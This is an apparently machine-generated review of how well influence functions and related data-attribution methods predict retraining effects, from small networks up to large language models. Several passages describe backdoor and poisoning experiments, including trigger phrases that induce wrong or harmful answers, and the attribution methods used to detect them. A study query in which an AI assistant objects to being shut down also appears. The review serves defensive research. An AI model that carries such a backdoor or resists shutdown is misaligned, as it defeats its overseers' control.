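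Averages over groups of examples can also hide opposite effects. In the arithmetic model, each format's average score was close to zero and changed sign between windows, because strongly helpful and strongly harmful blocks canceled out. Lee and colleagues then removed whole formats and trained on the remaining data for eight passes, starting from the checkpoint where the skill was just appearing. The model solved none of the 200 problems without worked examples and 126 without primitive facts, compared with an average of 148 when they removed the same number of blocks at random.

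## How closely do the estimates match retraining?

Rank correlations between estimated values and the results of retraining range from slightly below zero to 0.99. The highest come from tests that keep the random seed and data order fixed, remove a small random share of the data, and cover a short stretch of training. The estimates are usually worse for deep networks, high learning rates, and long runs. Even scores that are very accurate for one run can be useless for ranking individual examples in another.

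### The early failures

Koh and Liang had shown that influence functions could work in a network with 2,616 parameters. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested whether the method also worked in larger networks. Like Koh and Liang, they removed one training example at a time and retrained, starting from the finished model.

Their smallest tests used Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, for which they could compute the Hessian exactly. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the retraining results when they trained it with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. Without weight decay, the Hessian had no inverse until they added damping, and the correlation was 0.51. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered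 it. An approximate solver did only slightly worse than the exact Hessian, so most of the error came from the influence formula itself.

For larger networks, they picked the 40 training images with the most estimated influence on a test image. These are the rank correlations for the test image with the highest loss:

| Network | Digits, with weight decay | Digits, without | CIFAR-10, with weight decay | CIFAR-10, without |
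|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

With weight decay, the estimates' accuracy falls from the smallest network to the largest on both datasets. Weight decay has no consistent effect, since the estimates for three of the five networks on CIFAR-10 were more accurate without it.

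The correlations also depended heavily on the choice of examples. In the small convolutional network, correlations for the most influential training images ranged from 0.38 to 0.92, depending on the test image. They dropped sharply when Basu and colleagues used training images with scores around the 30th percentile. Testing only the top-scoring examples, as Koh and Liang did, therefore overstates a method's accuracy for most of the data.

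On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images. The measured changes in loss were also unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more epochs without removing any images, the loss on one test image fell by 0.68 and the loss on the other rose by 0.07. Removing one image in 1.2 million has a much smaller effect than that, so the low correlations may be due to errors in the measurements as much as errors in the estimates.

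In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) argued that much of the apparent failure came from how influence functions had been tested. They ran the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no statistically significant effect of depth or width. Basu and colleagues had reported no significance tests, so their trends on Iris may have been partly due to chance. However, Epifano and colleagues retrained only the top layer of each network, which may have hidden some of the effect of depth. With the other layers frozen, a classifier is essentially a logistic regression, and influence functions work well on logistic regressions.

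They also tested larger networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, where the estimates did become much less accurate as the networks grew. They attributed this partly to retraining from the finished model. On Iris, the test loss settled smoothly during retraining, but on the digits it jumped, which suggests that the model had left its original minimum. They also criticized rank correlation, because two of their comparisons scored about 0.85 even though the estimated and actual effects matched in size in only one.

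Epifano and colleagues concluded that the flawed tests gave no evidence against influence functions, but the tests don't support them either. Retraining from scratch lowered the correlations further in most of the networks that Bae and colleagues tested. *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025) points to another source of error that a better inverse Hessian does not correct, a validation loss that curves sharply around the trained model.

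### How much of a measured effect is noise

Noise from random seeds limits every method's score, as the formula from Vary and colleagues showed for the LDS. The limit is usually lower for single examples, because their effects are small. If the noise in each measurement has ten times the standard deviation of the true effects, even perfect estimates would have a correlation of only 0.10 with the measurements. Averaging each measurement over 100 pairs of runs would raise the correlation to 0.71.

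Removing several examples at once gives a clearer signal with less computation than repeated retraining. If the effect of removing a group is the sum of the individual effects, the total effect of k randomly chosen examples varies about √k times as much as the effect of one, while the noise stays about the same. Removing 100 examples at a time therefore improves the ratio of signal to noise as much as 100 repetitions would. Basu and colleagues suggested measuring groups for this reason after their ImageNet test. However, the effects of many examples may not sum in this way.

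Training with the same seed with and without the example removes much of this noise, but the effect can still differ from one seed to the next. If an effect averages 0.001 over seeds with a standard deviation of 0.003, and follows a normal distribution, it has the same sign as the average for only about 63% of seeds. Even a perfect estimate of the average would give the wrong sign for the other 37%.

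Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) studied this variation between runs from a Bayesian point of view. Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat it as part of what an attribution method should predict, along with the average.

### Exact rankings that disagree

Agreement can also be low without noise or poor approximations. Li and colleagues used logistic regression on images of clothing. They changed one part of the question at a time and compared the resulting rankings of 1,000 training examples. They then ran a similar test with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

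They measured agreement by Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders:

| Rankings compared | Logistic regression | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Effect after one step and after five steps | 0.957 | 0.970 |
| Effect after one step and influence function | 0.043 | 0.058 |
| Effect on the loss and on the lead over the runner-up class | 0.747 | 0.944 |
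| Effect on the loss and on the score of the correct class | 0.408 | 0.501 |
| Effect of removing an example and of raising its weight by a large amount | 0.771 | 0.060 |

A tau of 0.043 means that the two rankings put 52% of pairs in the same order, compared with an average of 50% for unrelated rankings. The rankings agreed more about the highest-ranked examples. Their top 5% overlapped by 38%, compared with 5% by chance, perhaps because examples with large gradients tend to have large effects on both measures.

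The inverse Hessian can reverse a ranking because it gives more weight to directions with low curvature. Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvatures of 1 and 0.01, and the query's gradient is (1, 1). Leaving out the learning rate and the size of the dataset, two training examples have these values:

| Gradient of the example | One-step value | Influence-function value |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.1) | 0.9 | −9 |
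| (−0.5, 0.1) | −0.4 | 9.5 |

At the next step, the parameters move in proportion to the gradient, so which example helps depends on the steep direction. If training continues to a new minimum, the same gradient moves the parameters 100 times as far in the flat direction as in the steep one, which reverses the ranking. Both rankings are correct, but a test that retrains to a minimum would make the one-step values look wrong.

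The choice of what to measure also affected accuracy after retraining. In their experiment with mislabeled CIFAR-10 images, Li and colleagues removed the 10% of images that TracIn rated most harmful and retrained the model. Test accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points when TracIn measured effects on the correct class's score, but by only 1.1 points when it measured effects on the loss. For influence functions, measuring effects on the lead over the runner-up class worked best, raising accuracy by 2.2 points.

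The same was true when they looked for the cause of one specific behavior. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model, on 5,000 science questions, including 500 poisoned examples that taught it to give a wrong answer when a certain kind of phrase appeared in a certain context. The attack worked 80.9% of the time. When they removed the 10% of examples that TracIn linked most strongly to the wrong answer's score and trained again, it worked 5.3% of the time, compared with 5.0% when they removed exactly the 500 poisoned examples. TracIn was much worse at finding these examples when it used the average loss over the whole response, which includes many tokens besides the answer.

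These results show that attribution can find a group of examples responsible for a behavior. They are a weaker test of the values assigned to individual examples, because a method can succeed by ranking most of the bad examples near the top.

### Near-perfect predictions for a fixed run

MAGIC has come closest to matching retraining. Its LDS was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, on which earlier methods did no better than chance. In both tests, Ilyas and Engstrom kept the run fixed and removed a random 1% of the data. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B to follow instructions and measured its loss on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes in loss. The predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC were so far off in scale that the researchers had to rescale them to fit them on the same graph.

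Several features of the test make such accuracy possible. The researchers fixed the seed and data order, so the results contain almost no noise. Removing 1% of the data keeps the new run close to the original, where the derivative gives a good approximation. MAGIC's accuracy fell as the researchers removed more data, up to 20%. The language models were also already pretrained, and fine-tuning usually changes a model much less than training from scratch. For Gemma-2B, the researchers used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters.

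The result still shows that a derivative through training can predict the effect of removing training data on a particular deep network. The low correlations of earlier methods were therefore not an unavoidable result of having many parameters or a non-convex loss.

### Optimizer, learning rate and remaining steps

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng and colleagues compared predictions with measured trajectory-specific leave-one-out effects, for 200 examples in each small image network and 50 in each language model. All the models in this table trained with AdamW, and the figures are rank correlations with the measured effects:

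| Model and data | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, digits | 10⁻³ | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 10⁻³ | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁴ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

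When Deng and colleagues trained the fully connected network with plain stochastic gradient descent at a learning rate of 10⁻³, the advantage of AdamW-influence reversed, with SGD-influence reaching 0.707 and AdamW-influence only 0.047. The advantage therefore comes from matching the formula to the optimizer, not from AdamW-influence being better in general.

Deng and colleagues call optimizer mismatch the dominant error in how earlier formulas describe training, but correcting it still leaves a poor match with retraining at high learning rates. In the fully connected network at a learning rate of 10⁻³, the correction raises the correlation only from 0.075 to 0.205.

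Almost all the remaining error comes from the estimated change in the final parameters. Deng and colleagues attribute it to the first-order approximation, which is less accurate for larger steps and whose errors build up over the rest of the run. But some of it may come from their use of an approximate Hessian and, for the language models, only a small random selection of parameters.

For GPT-2, the effect of training for more steps depended on the learning rate. Doubling the training set from 512 to 1,024 texts of 256 tokens also doubled the number of steps, from 48 to 96. This cut the correlation from 0.672 to 0.327 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, but only from 0.810 to 0.785 at 10⁻⁵. In the image networks, the estimates were better for examples used late in training. For the last few steps, they ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly at every learning rate.

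The good results at low learning rates call for some caution, because the models may have learned very little. The digit networks trained for only 78 steps. AdamW moves a parameter by at most about the learning rate at each step, so at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ no parameter could move by much more than 0.0008 in the whole run. The effect of skipping an example is easier to predict when training barely changes the model.

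Deng and colleagues also found a way to estimate the error for each example without retraining. In the image networks, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true error in the predicted parameters. A user could therefore identify the scores most likely to be wrong, but nobody has yet tested this on a language model.

### Whole runs and short windows

Lee and colleagues applied MAGIC to language models that learned arithmetic from scratch. For a model with 86 million parameters, they first tried to cover the whole run of 30,518 steps. The derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5% with each step backward. Even at 0.4%, this compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³, while 32-bit floating-point numbers only go up to about 10³⁸. As a result, 44.7% of the training blocks had no finite score.

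Limiting the size of the derivative at each step kept the numbers finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another. Twelve retrained subsets per seed are too few to distinguish such weak correlations from zero, but a true LDS close to 0.9 is very unlikely.

A number format with a larger range probably would not have solved the problem, because a derivative that grows this much suggests that training was not smooth enough for the derivative to predict the effect of removing training examples.

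Short windows that started from a saved checkpoint worked much better. Lee and colleagues checked their scores by removing random sets of 1% of the blocks:

| Parameters | Steps | Blocks per step | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 million | 25 | 512 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| 86 million | 100 | 256 | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| 86 million | 200 | 256 | 0.28 |
| 86 million | 400 | 256 | −0.08 |
| 152 million | 100 | 512 | 0.86 to 0.99 |

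The number of steps may not be the only cause of the decline. Lee and colleagues often changed the batch size and the number of steps together in their tests with the smaller model, so they do not name either as the main factor.

In the larger model, three of the four windows scored 0.99. The fourth, in which the model was just beginning to solve the test problems, scored 0.86. Effects may be harder to predict while a new skill is appearing, but one window isn't enough to be sure.

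Lee and colleagues also tried a simpler score, the dot product of the query's gradient and the block's gradient at the start of the window. It reached only 0.21 and 0.13 in the two windows of the larger model where they tested it. Gradients from the starting checkpoint therefore poorly predicted the effect of data over the next 100 steps, even though MAGIC predicted it accurately.

### Scores from one run in another run

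The scores usually matched retraining within their own window but did not carry over to other runs. Lee and colleagues compared four windows that used identical blocks but differed in batch size, optimizer or damping. The rank correlations between the windows' scores ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Different seeds gave correlations of 0.00 to 0.08, and the most influential 5% of blocks overlapped about as much as expected by chance.

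Suppose a block's score in each run is its average effect plus an independent part specific to that run. The correlation between two runs is then the share of the variance that comes from the average effects. At a correlation of 0.05, that share is only 5%, and the scores from one run would have a correlation of 0.22 (the square root of 0.05) with the average effects. Averaging over 20 runs would raise that correlation to 0.72, and averaging over 100 would raise it to 0.92.

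The calculation also suggests another reason for the low scores of earlier methods in MAGIC's tests. TRAK and EK-FAC are designed to estimate average effects, but the tests scored them on one fixed run. If the effects of CIFAR-10 images varied between runs as much as those of these arithmetic blocks, perfect estimates of the average effects would get an LDS of only about 0.22, close to the 0.25 that the best earlier method achieved. Nobody has shown that they vary this much, and the earlier methods certainly make errors too. But a low score on a single run doesn't show how well a method estimates the average.

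Patterns for whole formats, such as the large share of worked examples and primitive facts among the most influential blocks, were much more stable across runs. Claims about a format's influence are therefore safer than claims about a single block's influence.

The main exception was the fully trained versions of the smaller model, where web text became more prominent and worked examples less so. The model had already seen all the arithmetic blocks in those windows, while the web text was new to it. Lee and colleagues think this explains the change. If so, even a stable ranking of formats depends on what the model has already learned.

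### Removing a group of examples

Most methods predict the effect of removing a group of training examples by adding up their individual values, but this prediction can be inaccurate even when each value is correct.

One cause is that removing a group also removes its contribution to the curvature. For a model that fits the mean of n numbers, this made the estimate for a single number slightly too small. For a group of k numbers, the sum of the estimates is (n − k)/n of the true change, so the error grows with the size of the group. The sum is 99% of the true change when 1% of the data are removed, 80% when 20% are removed, and 50% when 50% are removed. This factor is the same for all groups of a given size, so it doesn't change how they rank. But in a model with many parameters, different groups contribute to the curvature in different directions, so the ranking can change.

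Basu and colleagues cite work by Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) as evidence that influence functions can be accurate for groups when the loss is convex. But convexity doesn't guarantee it. Suppose only two training examples affect a parameter w, both have a target of 2, and a small penalty pulls w toward zero. Training then minimizes

½(w − 2)² + ½(w − 2)² + 0.05w²

Now take a query with the loss ½(w − 2)²:

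| Training examples left | w | Loss on the query |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.90 | 0.005 |
| One | 1.82 | 0.017 |
| Neither | 0 | 2 |

Removing either example alone raises the loss by 0.012, so the two individual effects add up to 0.024. Removing both together raises the loss by almost 2, about 80 times that sum. A search for the most influential pair would miss these two if it picked the examples with the largest individual values.

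The sum can also be too large. If solving a problem requires two facts, removing either one may reduce performance as much as removing both. Adding the two effects then counts the same loss twice.

Such interactions matter more in larger groups, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group's size. In Lee and colleagues' tests, removing 1% of 25,600 blocks took out 256 blocks, which form 32,640 pairs. Removing a whole arithmetic format took out 3,200 blocks, which form about 5.1 million pairs. Many interactions in a random group are weak or cancel out, but those in a group of similar examples are more likely to have the same sign and add up.

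This helps explain why scores that were accurate for random removals did not predict the effect of removing a whole format. The worked examples' scores averaged close to zero, so adding them up would have predicted little effect, yet the model retrained without those examples solved no test problems. The two tests also differed in length, since the scores covered 100 steps and the retraining took eight passes through the data.

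The formats' shares of the most helpful blocks were a better guide. They ranked the four arithmetic formats in the same order as the number of problems the model lost when it trained without each one, though with only four formats, a random order would match one time in 24. The shares of the most harmful blocks gave the same order, so how strongly a format's blocks affected the model, in either direction, predicted how many problems it lost without them.

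Removing a group can also change the mix of the remaining data. When Lee and colleagues removed 3,200 blocks of web text, the model solved 15 more problems than after a random removal of the same size. But arithmetic then made up 57% of the training data instead of 50%, so the gain could have come from the larger share of arithmetic rather than from removing harmful text.

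## Do the estimates hold for large language models?

Retraining experiments have confirmed that influence estimates can find groups of fine-tuning texts responsible for a language model's behavior, even in models with several billion parameters. The evidence is much weaker for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, because checking the values of individual texts by retraining would take too much computation. The most careful tests of pretraining data used small models. In those tests, the top-ranked texts were usually related to the model's output, but often in unexpected ways.

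### What scale adds

A gradient has one number for every parameter, so at four bytes per number, a gradient of a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 32 gigabytes. The English part of C4, a collection of web pages, has 365 million texts, and storing a gradient for each one would take about 12 exabytes. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) used TrackStar to compress each gradient to 65,536 numbers, which reduces the total to about 96 terabytes.

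Every gradient must still be computed once. Li and colleagues, who developed the compression method LoRIF, point out that this can take about as much computation as training, because training a language model takes only one or a few passes through the data. LoRIF saves storage by approximating each layer's gradient, which is a table of numbers, as the product of one column and one row. A compressed gradient of 64 by 64 then takes 128 numbers instead of 4,096. For a model with 7 billion parameters, LoRIF needed about a twentieth of LoGra's storage at the same initial level of compression.

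The shortcuts can change the rankings. Sindlinger and colleagues applied K-FAC's curvature estimate in three ways, using 16 pairs of queries for each of several tasks. Two versions compressed the training gradients at random and agreed closely with each other, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.97. The third kept the full training gradients and simplified the query gradients, and its correlations with the other two were only 0.20 to 0.75.

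Language models also usually stop training before they reach a minimum, so the influence formula approximates the PBRF (how the model would change if we made it worse on one example while holding its other predictions in place) better than it approximates retraining. At a small scale, one can still measure how much this matters. The LoRIF researchers trained GPT-2 small 500 times, five times on each of 100 random halves of its data, and compared several methods:

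| Method | LDS | Time to score the training data for a batch of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of internal representations | 0.01 | 0.15 seconds |
| Similarity of compressed gradients | 0.06 | 3.5 minutes |
| LoGra | 0.31 | 3.5 minutes |
| LoRIF | 0.34 | 4.8 minutes |
| EK-FAC | 0.39 | 20 hours |

For larger models, researchers use a substitute that Chang and colleagues call the tail-patch score. They train the finished model for one more step on a retrieved text and measure how much the probability of the queried answer rises. On GPT-2 small, the tail-patch score and the LDS ranked the gradient-based methods similarly. On a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, LoRIF's best version scored 0.99% and LoGra scored 0.55%. On one with 70 billion parameters, the scores were 0.39% and 0.18%.

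A tail-patch score measures something close to step credit at the final model state. It shows how much the finished model would learn from a text, which can differ greatly from how much the model learned from that text during training. If a model already gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, no text can raise that probability by more than 0.01, not even the text from which the model learned the answer.

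### Influence in models with up to 52 billion parameters

The 2023 paper *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, by researchers from Anthropic and the University of Toronto, applied influence functions to four language models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. The largest network previously analyzed this way had about 300 million. The researchers used EK-FAC and considered only the parameters of the MLP layers, which process each token separately. They searched only a fraction of the pretraining data, so they probably missed some of the most influential texts.

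One query was a reply in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential texts shared short strings of words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but were otherwise mostly unrelated to it. One of these texts was about Anglican bishops in the American colonies. For the largest model, the top texts shared few words with the reply but had similar themes. In one, the computer HAL pleads with a spaceship's crew to stay, and in another, a man struggles to survive in a desert.

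Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) also reports that influence across languages grew with model size. The researchers translated the shutdown query into Korean and Turkish, and the ten English texts that had most influenced the original had considerably more influence on the translations in the larger models.

Even in the larger models, a training text still had substantial influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before the phrases related to the answer. For a prompt about the first president of the United States, a text that names the office and then George Washington should therefore have much more influence than one that names Washington first. Order probably matters because a language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so a text that names Washington first mainly trains the model to predict the office from the name.

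The influence was spread over many texts. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of texts accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. An influence score of 1 means that adding a copy of the text would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. In the 52-billion-parameter model, no text scored that high for any of the eight queries shown, and scores above 0.1, which correspond to a rise in probability of about 11%, were rare. The answers therefore did not seem to come from memorizing a few texts.

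Retraining would have taken too much computation, so the researchers checked the estimates against the PBRF instead, using several small networks and the language model with 810 million parameters. EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as the much slower LiSSA did, and better than plain gradient similarity. The researchers did not test how well the PBRF describes the effects of real training, or run the comparison on the larger models, which had the most abstract patterns. Random errors are unlikely to produce such consistent themes, so the patterns probably reflect something real about the models. But the patterns don't show that removing the HAL passage from the training data would have changed the reply.

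### A negative result from fine-tuning

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They used LoRA to fine-tune two chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, each with about 7 billion parameters. They then compared RepSim, which measures how similar the model's internal representations of two texts are, with three gradient-based methods: LiSSA, plain gradient similarity, and DataInf, a fast approximation to the influence formula.

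In the first task, they mixed 20 harmful examples with different numbers of harmless ones, and checked whether the top-ranked example for a harmful answer was itself harmful. In the second, they checked whether it belonged to the same class as the query, such as the same emotion or the same type of arithmetic problem. In the third, they trained the model to give harmful answers when a prompt contained a trigger phrase, and checked whether the top-ranked example contained the same trigger. These are the results for Llama 2:

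| Task | Gradient-based methods (% correct) | RepSim (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful data, 50% of the examples | 92.5 to 95.0 | 97.5 |
| Harmful data, 25% | 29.2 to 52.5 | 97.5 |
| Harmful data, 8% | 0.1 to 7.3 | 97.7 |
| Emotions, 5 classes | 26.7 to 33.2 | 88.5 |
| Sentence transformations, 10 classes | 14.0 to 39.0 | 100 |
| Arithmetic, 10 classes | 98.0 to 99.0 | 100 |
| One trigger phrase | 72.0 to 73.0 | 100 |
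| Three trigger phrases | 32.7 to 52.0 | 100 |
| Five trigger phrases | 26.0 to 42.6 | 100 |

When 8% of the data were harmful, the gradient-based methods did worse than picking an example at random. RepSim found fewer of the harmful examples than its accuracy suggests. Only 51% of its 20 top-ranked examples were harmful with Llama 2, and 16% with Mistral.

Li and colleagues give three explanations. The first is that damping can erase the curvature correction. With damping of 0.1, the formula multiplies the gradient by 10 in a direction with no curvature and by 9.9 in a direction with a curvature of 0.001. If nearly all directions are this flat, the formula reduces to gradient similarity, and the two methods scored alike in many of the tests. But the formula multiplies the gradient by only 0.099 in a direction with a curvature of 10, so the correction can still matter a lot in a few directions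 with high curvature. In the GPT-2 test above, the correction raised the LDS from 0.06 to 0.31.

The second explanation is that fine-tuning may not converge. As training went on, the accuracy of the gradient-based methods was low and unstable, while RepSim's stayed high. This fits the earlier finding that influence functions are unreliable for models that have not reached a minimum.

Li and colleagues consider the third explanation the most fundamental, which is that changes in a model's parameters don't necessarily correspond to changes in its behavior. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless data and on harmful data moved the parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose from 0.24% to 0.48% with the harmless data and to 90.95% with the harmful data. This result is a weak argument against influence functions, because they use the direction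 of the parameter change as well as its size. For example, if the query's gradient is (1, 0), a shift of (0.13, 0) changes the query's loss and a shift of (0, 0.13) does not, although both shifts have the same length.

The tests also mostly compare the rankings with labels rather than with the effects of removing data. Two texts about anger have the same label, but training on one need not help the model with the other. RepSim is well suited to finding texts of the same kind, yet a version of it had an LDS of only 0.01 on GPT-2 small, in a test that compared estimates with the results of retraining. EK-FAC had the highest LDS in that test, but Li and colleagues did not include it in theirs.

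The failure of the gradient-based methods on the harmful-data task is stronger evidence against them, because the harmful examples together did cause the behavior. Llama 2 answered 90.48% of harmful requests after training on the mixed data and 0.48% after training on harmless data alone. Removing just one of 20 similar examples might still have little effect, so even exact leave-one-out values might not rank a harmful example first. But someone cleaning a dataset needs to find the whole group, and the gradient-based methods failed to do that.

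Li and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the examples each method selected. For emotions and sentence transformations, the models trained on RepSim's selections did better, while for arithmetic all the selections worked about as well as the full dataset. This is more direct evidence that RepSim chose more useful data, although it tests whole selections rather than the values of individual examples.

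These results are a good reason to check fast influence estimates on small LoRA fine-tuning sets before trusting them, but they don't support a general conclusion about language models. MAGIC predicted retraining results almost perfectly on Gemma-2B, another model fine-tuned with LoRA, and TracIn found most of the poisoned examples in Qwen3-8B's fine-tuning data once it measured the score of the wrong answer.

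### Texts that state a fact and texts that change a prediction

Chang and colleagues tested this difference between relevance and influence with 5,415 factual prompts, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". For each prompt, they searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for the source of the answer. An average of 2.5 sentences stated each fact.

TrackStar did better than the other influence methods both at finding sentences that state the fact and on the tail-patch score. BM25, a standard keyword search that gives more weight to rare words, was even better at finding them, but the sentences TrackStar found raised the probability of the right answer more than BM25's did.

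Sentences that state a fact are easier to find with the keyword search because they almost always contain the names involved. A search for "Carleton College" excludes nearly all of the 19.6 million sentences, whatever the model has learned. An influence method has to identify the same sentences by their effect on the model's parameters, and that effect also depends on everything else the model has learned.

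A text can raise the probability of an answer without stating the fact. Many of the influential texts that Chang and colleagues examined strengthened the model's priors about a type of relation, a common entity or a name. For example, a model trained on texts about many American colleges will give "USA" a higher probability as the country of a college it has learned little about.

A text can also state the fact but have little effect. If the model already predicts the country confidently, most of the text's gradient comes from other tokens that the model predicts less well. TrackStar's scaling makes up for the gradient's small size, but its direction may have little to do with the fact.

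The number of candidates also makes a large difference, so a method that does well on a short list can be useless for searching a training corpus. Chang and colleagues measured the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average over queries of one divided by the position of the first correct sentence. TRAK scored 0.401 when each query had only 300 wrong candidates, as in earlier studies, but 0.001 on the full set.

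In larger models and models trained on more tokens, influential texts were more likely to state the fact. But when Ruis and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, they found a supporting document among the 500 most influential for only 30% to 55% of factual questions, according to Sindlinger and colleagues.

### Training without a pattern or a fact

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on training data they controlled. They removed every sentence they could find that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact, trained one model on the full data and another on what was left, and kept the queries that only the first model got right. For each query, they counted how many of the ten sentences with the highest estimated influence were among the removed sentences.

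They trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, and tested four grammatical patterns:

- quantifiers after "there", as in "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars"
- reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself" but not "The boy hurt herself"
- words such as "anymore" that usually need a negation
- word order in questions, as in "Which girls ran?" but not "Which ran girls?"

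To rank the training sentences, they subtracted each sentence's influence on the wrong version of the query from its influence on the right one. The two versions differ only in the pattern, so the subtraction should cancel influences that have nothing to do with it. These are the results for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, all in percent. The last three columns give the share of the top ten sentences that contained the pattern:

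| Pattern | Accuracy with / without the sentences | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 98.1 / 91.3 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Words that need a negation | 86.0 / 54.0 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Word order in questions | 58.7 / 44.5 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Reflexive pronouns | 75.0 / 49.9 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |

K-FAC did best on all four patterns. TrackStar did best on facts, but at most 35% of its top ten sentences linked the two names in the fact. In a second model, trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia, the highest share was 26%.

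Ranking by the right sentence alone worked nearly as well as the subtraction for the quantifiers and questions, but much worse for the reflexive pronouns and the words that need a negation. A user who wants to explain an ordinary output usually has no matching wrong version, so the table may overstate how well the methods work in practice.

BM25 found sentences with reflexive pronouns 100% of the time. The test favored a keyword search like BM25, because the researchers had chosen which of these sentences to remove by searching for the pronouns, and the right and wrong queries differ only in the pronoun. BM25 matched the best influence method on questions but did worse on the other two patterns and on facts.

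#### What the other sentences contained

Reflexive sentences made up a small share of the top ten, but many of the others still had a plausible connection to the target pattern. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it can teach a model that "his" refers to "boy", which helps it choose "himself".

Sindlinger and colleagues cite a removal test that supports this. Dai and colleagues (2026) studied 15 grammatical patterns and removed the most influential sentences that did not contain the pattern. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of random sentences.

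For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. About 22% were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues think scaling gradients to length 1 causes this, because a single name makes up more of the gradient in a very short text.

#### How well the removal isolated the cause

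The removal worked much better for grammar than for facts. In the Wikipedia model, it lowered accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3% on the 3,221 facts whose two names appeared together in at least ten sentences. The full model got 261 facts right that the model trained without the sentences got wrong, but the reverse was true of another 158. The researchers attribute some of those 158 to the multiple-choice format, since a model trained without texts about Warsaw is also less likely to choose Warsaw wrongly when the question is about another capital. Each model was trained only once, and the two were trained on the remaining data in different orders, so some of the 261 facts may have changed for reasons unrelated to the missing sentences.

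The same problem affects the smallest models. With 68 million tokens, removing the sentences with reflexive pronouns from the training data raised accuracy from 58.1% to 61.7%. There were 276 queries that only the full model got right and 312 that only the model trained without those sentences got right. K-FAC's top ten contained more reflexive sentences at this size than at 5.6 billion tokens, but there is little evidence that the model learned the pattern from them.

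The removed sentences also tended to be easier to find when the model had learned from them. For most patterns and definitions of learning, the top ten contained more of the removed sentences for queries that depended on the removed data than for other queries, though the difference was small for reflexive pronouns and questions. The study did not record when training used each sentence, so it can't show whether influence functions find early examples less reliably than late ones.

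### Measuring the effect on a concept

Someone looking for the cause of a general trait, such as flattering the user, may not care about the exact wording of one answer. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) measures a training example's influence on the strength of a concept inside the model instead of on the loss for a query.

At each layer, a language model represents a text as a list of numbers called activations. A concept can correspond to a direction in the space of possible activations. One way to find such a direction is to train a simple classifier to separate texts that contain the concept from texts that don't. The strength of the concept in a text is the dot product of the direction and the text's activations. If the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the activations are (2, 1), the strength is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.

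The rest of the method is an ordinary influence function. Let s(q) be the gradient of the concept's strength on a query q. The estimated rise in the strength due to a training example z is then

−(1/n) s(q) · H⁻¹ g(z)

The minus sign appears because training lowers the loss on z, while a positive score here means that z strengthens the concept.

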